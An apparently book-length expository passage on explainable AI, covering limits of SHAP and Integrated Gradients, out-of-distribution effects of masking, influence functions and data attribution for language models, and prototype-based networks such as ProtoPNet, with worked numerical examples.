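Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a general result about complete and linear methods, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature *j* moves by up to δ from its present value *xⱼ*. There are two candidates: the output follows a curve *g*₀, which might rise, or a curve *g*₁, which might fall. The user sees only the feature's score φ and applies some rule *h*(φ), which gives the probability of concluding "*g*₁". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

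- Specificity (Spec) is the chance of correctly staying with *g*₀, in the worst case over all models that follow *g*₀ near *xⱼ*.
- Sensitivity (Sens) is the chance of correctly concluding *g*₁, in the worst case over all models that follow *g*₁ there.

The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and for every rule,

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A user who ignores the score and tosses a coin gets ½ for each, which meets this limit. A user who always answers "*g*₀" gets 1 and 0, which also meets it. So no way of reading the score is guaranteed to beat guessing.

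The proof constructs models that differ in just the respect that the user cares about and still get the same score:

1. Choose any behaviour *g* near *xⱼ* and any score φ.
2. Let the model follow *g* within δ of *xⱼ*. Outside that range, continue it as a straight line with slope β, over a region that contains some of the baseline inputs.
3. By linearity, the feature's score is what it would get on its own. By completeness, that is *g*(*xⱼ*) minus the model's average over the baseline.
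4. Changing β changes the average but leaves the model's behaviour near *xⱼ* alone. Some value of β therefore produces exactly the score φ.
5. Do this once for *g*₀ and once for *g*₁, with a score of 0 both times. The rule receives the same number in both cases, so it concludes "*g*₁" with the same probability, *p* = *h*(0).
6. Specificity is then at most 1 − *p* and sensitivity at most *p*, so they add up to at most 1.

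The theorem requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the range of interest and a family of models flexible enough to contain these constructions, as ordinary neural networks are. The same argument applies to a feature that has no effect, so a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how long patients survived.

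The theorem doesn't apply to weighted sums, because their slope is the same everywhere, so the slope at the case also describes how the model behaves far from it. It doesn't cover occlusion or Grad-CAM either, because they are not complete. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer. The proof also leaves out the conditional form of SHAP, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

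The more serious limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case. The proof uses models designed to make the scores misleading, and training may rarely produce similar ones. A user who knows more about the model may be able to rule them out. Experiments are needed to determine whether scores from real networks do better than guessing.

### Ten networks for each dataset

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random starting points, on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approvals, the origin of wines and the age of shellfish, and three were sets of small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They used these outputs to check the answers that a user would get from the scores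 to two questions. The first was whether raising the feature raises the output, which the user infers from a high positive score. The second was whether the output is especially sensitive to the feature, which the user infers from a large score of either sign.

On the tabular data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tasks and no better on others. On the images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

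Some of the failure on the first question probably comes from the rule for reading scores, "a positive score means raise the feature." This rule fails even for the bank's formula, where following it would mean the refused applicant should earn less. Bilodeau and colleagues adopted it because other researchers use scores this way, so the experiment is a fair test of that practice, but a more careful reader of the same scores might do better. Consistent with this, Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was every feature's minimum rather than its average. Nobody is below the minimum, so the sign problem in the loan example can't arise. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every rule.

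In the image experiments, the features were single pixels, ten sampled for each test, and people rarely draw conclusions from one pixel. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test whether the total score of a larger region, such as a beak, predicts what happens when that region changes.

### Querying the model

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to skip the scores and ask the model directly. A user who wonders whether a feature matters can change it, run the model again and see. They work out how many tries this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the user tries *n* random values and reports an effect whenever one of them moves the output by more than ε, then a model that ignores the feature never causes a false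 alarm. The chance of detecting a real effect is

Sens = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and an effect of 1%, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of tries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a 90% chance takes about 20,000 tries.

This advice is easy to follow with bank data, where changing income means entering another number, but harder with a photograph, where someone has to decide what to put in place of the beak.

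### Unnatural inputs

A network's output may change in an occlusion test because a photograph with a grey square over a bird's beak is unlike anything in its training data. LIME, SHAP and most tests of whether a heatmap is faithful depend on thousands of such inputs.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show how large the effect can be. Their network correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan that had nothing to do with the tumour, the answer changed to "healthy", though the tumour was still visible. As they covered more of each scan, the network's answers shifted towards "healthy", even when they avoided the central area where tumours are most likely to be. LIME or SHAP would have marked these irrelevant patches as important to the diagnosis.

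Reporting the drop in output does describe how the model behaves, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing the features caused it. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. On kinds of input that never occurred in training, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. They imagine a language model trained to rate single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the method compares the model's output for that word with its output for a blank symbol. The symbol never appeared in the training data, so half of every comparison has nothing to do with what the model learned about words.

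Their solution is to make blanks a normal part of training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label but most of the words removed. On six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more stable when words were missing. The method doesn't help explain a model that is already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

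Hase and colleagues then looked for the words that most support a prediction, meaning that the model stays confident when it has only those words, or loses confidence without them. They gave every method the same amount of computing. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not consistently beat a search that tried random selections of words and kept the best. The only method that did was their own search, which improves a selection of words step by step by querying the model. This supports the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues that if users can say exactly what they want to know about the effect of a change, searching for it directly works better than inferring it from general-purpose scores.

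Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that takes less computation and corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. They replace the class scores *z* that the model gives for a partly covered input with *Wz* + *b*, choosing *W* and *b* so that the corrected answers match the model's answers on the uncovered inputs as closely as possible. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the drift more than retraining or redesigning the network, though retraining worked best on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP scores for the scans also improved. But the measure of drift only compares how often the model gives each answer with and without the covering. Some drift towards "healthy" is right when the covering hides the tumour, and getting the overall frequencies right doesn't guarantee that the score of any particular patch is right.

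Another approach is to fill the gap with something realistic, such as a generated background. The input then looks natural, but the user is measuring the difference between this beak and whatever the generator put in its place. Filling in missing values from similar cases can give credit to features that the model never uses, as happened with the moving company's hiring model.

Sridhar and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can use this problem to hide a model's reliance on race or gender. If the model can distinguish the unnatural copies from real applications, it can discriminate on the real ones but not on the copies, and LIME and SHAP will mostly reflect how it treats the copies.

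### Where and what

Even if a map has passed all these tests and the auklet's beak did matter to the classifier, the map doesn't show whether the classifier used the beak's colour, shape, outline or position below the eye. Tables hardly have this problem. The column "debt" means one thing, so a user who knows that debt mattered knows what the model used.

When a heatmap highlights part of an image, people tend to infer for themselves what the network detected there. An eye specialist who finds a lesion under the bright spot on a retinal photograph will conclude that the network detected the lesion, but it may have responded the same way to any pale patch of that size. The location is also less exact than a Grad-CAM map suggests, because each cell of a late layer draws on a much larger area of the photograph than the square it colours.

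A heatmap can correctly show which part of an image a network used without showing what the network learned from it. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network still has to use the strokes of a handwritten 0, since there is nothing else in the picture. Its heatmap can therefore highlight the digit, just like the heatmap of a network that has learned what zeros look like, even though it has only memorized arbitrary answers. This makes a highlight in the right place weak evidence that a model works as it should. A highlight on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, is more useful because it gives the user something specific to investigate.

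To find out which property of a highlighted region the classifier used, a user has to keep the region and change one property at a time. Repainting the auklet's orange beak grey, without changing its shape, tests whether the classifier used the colour, whereas covering the beak removes both its colour and its shape.

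## Showing similar or influential training examples

A training example, unlike a heatmap, shows a whole case with its answer. A user who sees three training photographs of auklets may conclude that the new bird looks like them, so the model's label is correct. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) cites a report that people have more confidence in predictions explained by similar cases than in those explained by contributing features.

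The confidence that examples justify depends on how the method picked them. Nearest neighbours resemble the case, influential examples shaped the model's output on it, and prototypes summarize a whole class. The three sets may have no photographs in common.

### Nearest neighbours

For a table of numbers, a simple distance adds up the differences between two cases, each divided by the typical spread *sᵢ* of that feature:

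d(x, x′) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / sᵢ

Suppose the bank lent to three people before it had its model, so it knows how each loan ended. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and 1 year in the job.

| Past applicant (income, debt, years) | Distance from the refused applicant | Outcome | Score in the bank's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (42, 14, 1) | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.35 | Defaulted | −0.6 |
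| (38, 16, 2) | 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 0.68 | Defaulted | −0.8 |
| (45, 12, 1) | 0.25 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.0 | Repaid | −0.25 |

If the bank shows only the two nearest applicants, the evidence for refusing looks unanimous. Including the third, who repaid, reveals that it is mixed, and nothing in the formula determines how many applicants to show. It also matters whether the bank reports the applicants' outcomes or the model's decisions about them. The model would refuse all three, so a list of its decisions would look more convincing than a list of outcomes.

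For photographs, the usual choice is distance in the latent space. If *h(x)* is the list of numbers that a late layer computes for input *x*, the distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. A common alternative is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ignores their lengths.

Cases that a model treats alike may look different to people. The bank's model computes only a single number from each application, the score. Someone with an income of 100, a debt of 45 and 1 year in the job scores −0.8, the same as the refused applicant. The two are identical by score, but the distance between them, measured as in the table, is 10.5.

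### Influential examples

To find out whether a training example affected a decision, developers could delete the example, retrain the model and compare the results. Testing every example this way would take one training run per example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

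Let *L(z, θ)* be the loss, the model's error on example *z* when its parameters are θ. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give the training example *z* a little extra weight, ε, in the average that training minimizes.
2. Work out how the best parameters move in response.
3. Work out how that movement changes the loss on the case at hand, *z*′.

The result is the influence function:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

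The gradients here are slopes with respect to the model's parameters, not the pixels. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change, which indicates how sharply that loss rises when they move in each direction from their trained values. Removing one of *n* examples means lowering its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated change in loss is −I/*n*. If that number is positive, the example was helpful, because removing it would make the model worse on this case. Sign conventions vary, and in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

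A training example's influence depends on more than its resemblance to the input. Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so outliers have more influence. An example also has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that few other examples constrain.

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. For the classifier that relied on distances between raw pixels, the influential photographs were close to the test image. For the other, a deep network, some of the photographs that most helped it recognize a fish were of dogs that the network represented very differently from the test image, so a search for nearest neighbours would have missed them.

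In another experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately skewed the training data to test whether the method could find the cause of the resulting errors. The model used 127 features to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The training data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The problem was hard to spot from the model's weights, since 14 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for a randomly chosen child whose outcome the model got wrong, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. This is good evidence that the method can find the source of an error, at least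 in a simple model that meets the formula's assumptions.

### One point that carries a prediction

Bacha and George give an example small enough to calculate by hand. Ridge regression fits a weighted sum to data while penalizing large weights, with a penalty of strength λ. The true rule is *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. All training points but one have *x*₂ = 0, so they contain no information about the second weight. The exception is the point (0, *c*), whose value is *c*. For a new point (0, *t*), the model predicts

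t × c² / (c² + λ)

All of this prediction comes from the one exceptional point. With *c* = 2, λ = 1 and *t* = 0.5, the prediction is 0.4, a little below the true value of 0.5. If another training point lies at (0.1, 0), it contributes nothing, even though it is only about 0.5 away from the new point and the exceptional one is 1.5 away.

With the same numbers, influence functions underestimate the effect of removing the exceptional point. Retraining without it would lower the prediction from 0.4 to 0, but the formula estimates a fall to only 0.32. The formula measures the effect of a tiny change in the point's weight and assumes that the effect grows in proportion until the point is removed. Here, slightly lowering the weight has little effect because no other training point bears on *x*₂. The formula still ranks the training points correctly, since it gives all the others zero influence.

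### Comparing gradients

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of them. Koh and Liang approximate its effect. A cheaper method leaves it out and measures whether the two gradients point in the same direction:

similarity = cos(∇L(z′, θ), ∇L(z, θ))

Bacha and George explain the idea with one further training step that slightly lowers the loss on *z*. The step also lowers the loss on *z*′ if the two gradients point the same way, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. When their network mistook a sheep for a dog, one of the most harmful training images was a dalmatian that resembled the sheep. The score describes what more training on *z* would do to the finished model, not what would have happened without *z*.

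### Prototypes and criticisms

Some methods choose prototypes by clustering the data and taking the example at the centre of each cluster. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that typical examples alone give too simple a picture. Their method, MMD-critic, adds "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

It uses a similarity measure *k* that is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they get further apart. To choose prototypes, it minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the dataset and the selection:

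MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, s) + average k(s, s′)

Here *x* and *x*′ range over the dataset, and *s* and *s*′ over the prototypes. The middle term favours examples in crowded regions, and the last one penalizes prototypes that duplicate each other. The algorithm adds one prototype at a time, always the one that improves the total most. It then compares how crowded each place is in the data and in the selection:

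f(x) = average k(x, data) − average k(x, prototypes)

Criticisms are examples where *f(x)* is far above or below zero, selected with an extra term that rewards variety. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in costumes. If the bank applied the method to everyone who repaid, the prototypes might all be people with several years in their jobs. The past applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 12 and 1 year in the job could then appear as a criticism. Without that example, the refused applicant might think that nobody like them had ever repaid.

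Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study in which people assigned a new photograph to one of six groups of animals. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, and 55% with randomly chosen examples. But the study had only four participants, a weakness Jitkrittum (2017) also points out in the slides *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* In a later comparison, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), MMD-critic scored 53.18 with prototypes alone and 50.64 with criticisms added. The case for criticisms therefore rests mainly on the argument that a summary should include exceptions, rather than on evidence that people use them well.

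MMD-critic also doesn't need the model's decisions. It summarizes the data, so to learn about the model, a developer still has to run it on the selected examples.

### Does the model use the resemblance?

A deep network usually classifies a new image without looking up its training images, so the explanation method finds similar examples afterwards. Some networks are exceptions and compare the new image with learned parts of training images. Hanawa and colleagues propose three minimal tests for methods that find examples afterwards.

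Hanawa and colleagues ran three tests on six datasets of images, text and tables. The randomization test, also used for heatmaps, requires the ranking of training examples to change when random numbers replace the model's parameters. The identical class test requires the top example to belong to the class that the model predicted. For the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones and retrained the model. If the new image shows a cat, the top example should also be a cat, not a frog from the same merged class.

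| Measure of similarity | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 88% | 63% |
| Distance over all hidden layers | Failed | 85% | 69% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

Distance between raw inputs does not depend on the model, so it automatically fails the randomization test. Distance over all layers failed because the ranking hardly changed under randomization on some datasets. A user who sees neighbours chosen either way may learn something about the data but little about the classifier.

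Influence functions did badly on the class tests because they kept returning the same few training examples with extremely large gradients, whatever the new image showed. The cosine removes this effect by dividing by the lengths of the gradients. Bacha and George had the same problem, often getting outliers from influence functions, and chose the cosine instead.

The influence estimates may still have been right. Hanawa and colleagues designed the class tests to measure plausibility, since users may stop trusting a good model if its explanations look illogical. A photograph of a dog can help a network recognize a fish, and a mislabelled photograph can affect many decisions. Such examples help developers looking for faults, but they will puzzle most users.

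A high score on the class test also doesn't show that the model's decision is right, because both the test and the gradient for the new image use the class that the model predicted. If the classifier mistakes an auklet for a cormorant, a method that passes the test will show cormorants. Hanawa and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, the cosine of gradients contains a factor that is never negative for examples of the predicted class but can be negative for others. This method therefore tends to find examples that agree with the model's prediction.

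### Wrong labels and shared traits

Even if the model treats two cases alike, the old case supports the decision only if its label is right, and finding nearest neighbours doesn't show which labels might be wrong. Koh and Liang tested whether influence could help find wrong labels. They switched the labels of a random 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a person checking the emails in different orders. The simulated person found the errors faster by starting with the emails that had the most influence on their own loss than by starting with those that the model fitted worst or checking at random.

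The bank's labels have a different problem. They record a fact, whether someone repaid, but only for people who got a loan. If the bank refused most applicants with short job histories, the few it accepted were probably unusual in some other way, and their outcomes may not show whether the rest would have repaid.

Similar examples also don't show which shared trait matters. A short time in the job doesn't by itself explain why the two past applicants defaulted. They had been in their jobs for 1 or 2 years, but the applicant who repaid had been in theirs for only 1. Three photographs of auklets might share an orange beak, a pose and the sea behind the bird, and the classifier could be using any of these traits. Heatmaps drawn on the training images can narrow this down.

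### How stable are influence estimates?

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A deep network's loss has many low points, and training often stops before reaching one. Koh and Liang found that the formula still worked on a small network with about 2,600 parameters, where the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the comparison of estimated and actual influence to larger networks. To measure actual influence, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on each test image, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the existing parameters. For the handwritten-digit test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for the small network but 0.22 for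 a 50-layer one. Without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, the correlation for the small network was 0.35. Results on small colour photographs were more mixed, with some deep networks above 0.6. For a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

Influence scores can also change when the test image changes slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that in a simple network, the scores become more sensitive to such changes as the number of input dimensions grows.

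Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining used as a check. In the largest network, Basu and colleagues found that two more rounds of training on all the images, with none removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. The effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million could easily be too small to detect among changes of that size. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures used to validate the estimates.

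Another reply is that the formula measures something other than the effect of removing an example. To apply it to a deep network, researchers add a damping term to the Hessian, since otherwise its inverse may not exist. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that such repairs move the result away from the effect of deleting an example and retraining. The scores may still be useful for ranking examples, but a user can't conclude from them that the model would have decided differently without a particular photograph.

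### Tracing a language model's output

With language models, people want to know which documents led to a given answer. Developers could use this to find the source of an error, and publishers to claim payment. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists several ways to make the calculation manageable, such as approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients, following the model through its training, or retraining on random subsets of the data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then ranks training samples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. *Concept Influence* (2026) lets users ask about a chosen behaviour of the model instead of one output.

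Researchers test these methods by checking either whether the scores predict how retrained models behave or whether known supporting documents rank near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with a search for known evidence. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without the sentences their filters had matched to a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For outputs that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the pattern, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version, such as "There are all cars", from its influence on a correct one, such as "There are few cars".

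Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained that pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. Many of the highly ranked sentences without a reflexive pronoun were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, most of one method's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two. The retraining experiment suggests that this is because a model can learn a fact in several ways, so there may be no single document to credit. The full Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported, and the model trained without the relevant sentences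 failed on only 261 of those. It could get the rest from indirect clues or from sentences that the filter had missed.

Larger models are not clearly easier to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes that in large language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

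Different methods can also identify different documents as influential for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. In a dispute over payment, for example, a company could use whichever method gave a publisher's articles the lowest scores.

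## Networks that classify by comparison with prototypes

Similar examples usually come from a separate search after the network has decided, but some networks use comparison to reach the decision. They measure how closely parts of a new photograph resemble parts of training photographs, and those measurements determine the answer. The best-known design is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested on 200 species of bird and 196 models of car. Users see a patch of the new photograph, such as a beak, beside a matching patch of a training photograph, and may conclude that they understand why the network chose that species.

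### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

For the birds, the calculation has five steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of a few hundred numbers, which gives the position of one patch in the latent space.
2. The network compares these patches with its prototypes, which are lists of the same length. Each species has ten, so there are 2,000 in all.
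3. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)).
4. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities, which belongs to the best-matching patch.
5. For each species, it multiplies every prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The small number ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a prototype head of its species, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing.

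Suppose a small network knows only two species, the crested auklet and the red-faced cormorant, and has two prototypes for each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. With invented distances for a new photograph, the sum looks like this:

| Prototype | d² to the best patch | Similarity | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auklet beak | 0.10 | 2.40 | Auklet |
| Auklet crest | 0.25 | 1.61 | Auklet |
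| Cormorant beak | 0.50 | 1.10 | Cormorant |
| Cormorant neck | 1.00 | 0.69 | Cormorant |

The auklet gets 2.40 + 1.61 = 4.01 and the cormorant gets 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. A standard formula (softmax) converts these totals into probabilities, here 90% for the auklet. The beak accounts for 1.30 of the auklet's lead of 2.22. If the auklet-beak prototype had scored 0 and the other similarities had stayed the same, the network would have classified the bird as a cormorant, by 1.79 to 1.61. The table also shows how much the beak added to the cormorant's total, which a heatmap for "auklet" leaves out.

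### How a prototype becomes a real patch

When training begins, a prototype is a list of numbers not linked to any picture. Chen and colleagues first train the network and the prototypes together. They penalize wrong answers and reward the network if each photograph has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and all its patches are far from the prototypes of other species.

The next step, projection, moves each prototype to the nearest patch, in the latent space, from any training photograph of its species. From then on, the prototype is exactly the list of numbers that the network computes for that patch, so the photograph can serve as its picture.

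In the last stage, Chen and colleagues adjust the weights in the final sum. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, and the adjustment pushes the negative weights towards 0. The network then relies less on reasoning such as "this is an auklet because it doesn't have a cormorant's neck".

Projection could change the network's answers, since it moves the prototypes. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the right species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, the proof requires a lead of about 14 points or more, over twice the woodpecker's head score, so it covers only confident decisions. In practice, using prototypes lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. Across six underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to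 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes.

### The argument for built-in explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped design ProtoPNet, has urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a heatmap may misdescribe how a network reached its decision, because it comes from a separate calculation made afterwards. ProtoPNet's explanation can't be wrong in this way because it consists of the quantities that the network added up to reach its answer.

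They use the same argument against finding prototypes for an ordinary network after it has been trained. A researcher could search for the training patches that most strongly activate one of its filters and present them as prototypes, but those patches would have played no part in the network's decision.

Built-in prototypes also let developers inspect a network before it classifies anything new. A user study in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) used a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with artificial patches added. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly responded to the patches, and participants had to find and remove those prototypes.

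The argument is sound for the final sum. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) checked ProtoPNet against the axioms for importance scores, such as completeness and linearity, and found that a weighted sum satisfies them all. They propose dropping the logarithm so that the class score is also linear in the distances.

Most of the computation happens before the network adds up the similarity scores, in an ordinary convolutional network that turns an image of a beak into a list of numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that built-in explanations need checking applies to this part. The explanation correctly shows that the network computed a similarity of 2.40 between two patches, but it does not show what the patches have in common, so users have to work that out from the pictures.

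### Trees, shared prototypes and recent designs

A set of 2,000 prototypes is hard to inspect, so later designs use fewer. ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype. ProtoTree replaces the sum with a decision tree that checks at each fork whether the photograph contains a certain part. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) gives ProtoTree's similarity formula as e^(−d²), which runs from 0 to 1. The network sends the photograph down both branches, weighting the "present" branch by the similarity and the "absent" branch by the remainder. With d² = 0.1, the weights are about 90% and 10%. Each branch ends in a set of probabilities for the species. The network averages these by weight, so the absence of a part can also count as evidence.

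*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lists ProtoPool and ProtoTree with 202 prototypes each for 200 bird species. With the same underlying network, ProtoPool identified 85.5% of the birds correctly and ProtoTree 82.2%.

More recent work has made the prototypes more coherent and the training simpler. According to *OPAL* (2026), the prototypes in PIP-Net, an earlier design, correspond to consistent object parts. *OPAL* trains its own network in a single stage.

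*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large vision model trained on images without labels, and leaves it unchanged. It learns a dictionary of 1,024 part concepts, such as "wheel", and describes each image with at most 16 of them. Each location in the image belongs to exactly one concept, and a separate code records how the part looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. A small network then reconstructs the original model's summary of the image from this description alone.

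On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a classifier using the reconstructed summary was right 83.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the original model. This largely resolves earlier doubts about whether prototype methods could handle more than birds and cars. The classifier gets all its information about the image through the part concepts, but its last step is less transparent than ProtoPNet's because a transformer network combines the concepts, so a user can't add up the class score by hand.

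### Similar to the network, similar to people

"This looks like that" explains a decision to people only if the network's measure of similarity matches what looks similar to them. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet treats as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

For the first test, they added noise to photographs of birds, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to see. They chose the noise so that a prototype of a bird's head would match some other part of the bird, such as its stomach. The network still named the right species, but it now reported a stronger match between the prototype head and the stomach than it had for the real head. In a larger trial with 200 photographs, they tried to move the match for each of the five best prototypes. At least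 one attempt succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one underlying network and for 93% with another.

Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The other test used JPEG compression, which is more likely than this noise to occur by accident. It makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. When the test photographs were compressed in the same way, the networks identified 80% to 82% of them correctly. On the uncompressed originals, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%, and the similarities to the best prototypes dropped sharply, though the pictures looked almost the same.

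The networks had learned to use the traces of compression, but the explanation still showed one bird's wing beside another's. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, restored accuracy on the original images to 76–78% and made the similarities more stable, but didn't entirely remove the problem.

Training helps to explain the gap. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, point out that a match is useful to the network whenever the patch is closer to a prototype of the right class than to prototypes of the others, even if people wouldn't see the patch and prototype as similar. They trained TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet that measures similarity by angle, to distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and similar animals with only one prototype per group. It reached about 88% accuracy, but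 the matched parts barely resembled the prototypes.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of a newer bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. The classifier still identified 77.8% to 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 84.5% to 87.2% before. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey, describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. Its example is a case from the HIVE user study in which a ProtoTree gave similarity scores above 0.95 to parts that look quite different.

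### Where the match is

To show users the matched region, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5% of values. The enlarged grid is a heatmap with the same weaknesses as an enlarged Grad-CAM map. Each cell can depend on more of the photograph than it covers, and any smooth shading probably comes from the enlargement, according to *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024).

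Wolf and colleagues use a tiny network to prove that the box can be completely wrong. The input is a picture of 3 × 3 pixels in which only the top left pixel is lit. Each of the network's two layers gives every pixel the value of its upper left neighbour, and the second layer also shrinks the picture to 2 × 2 cells. The lit pixel ends up in the bottom right cell, so enlarging the grid marks the bottom right of the picture, where no pixel was lit.

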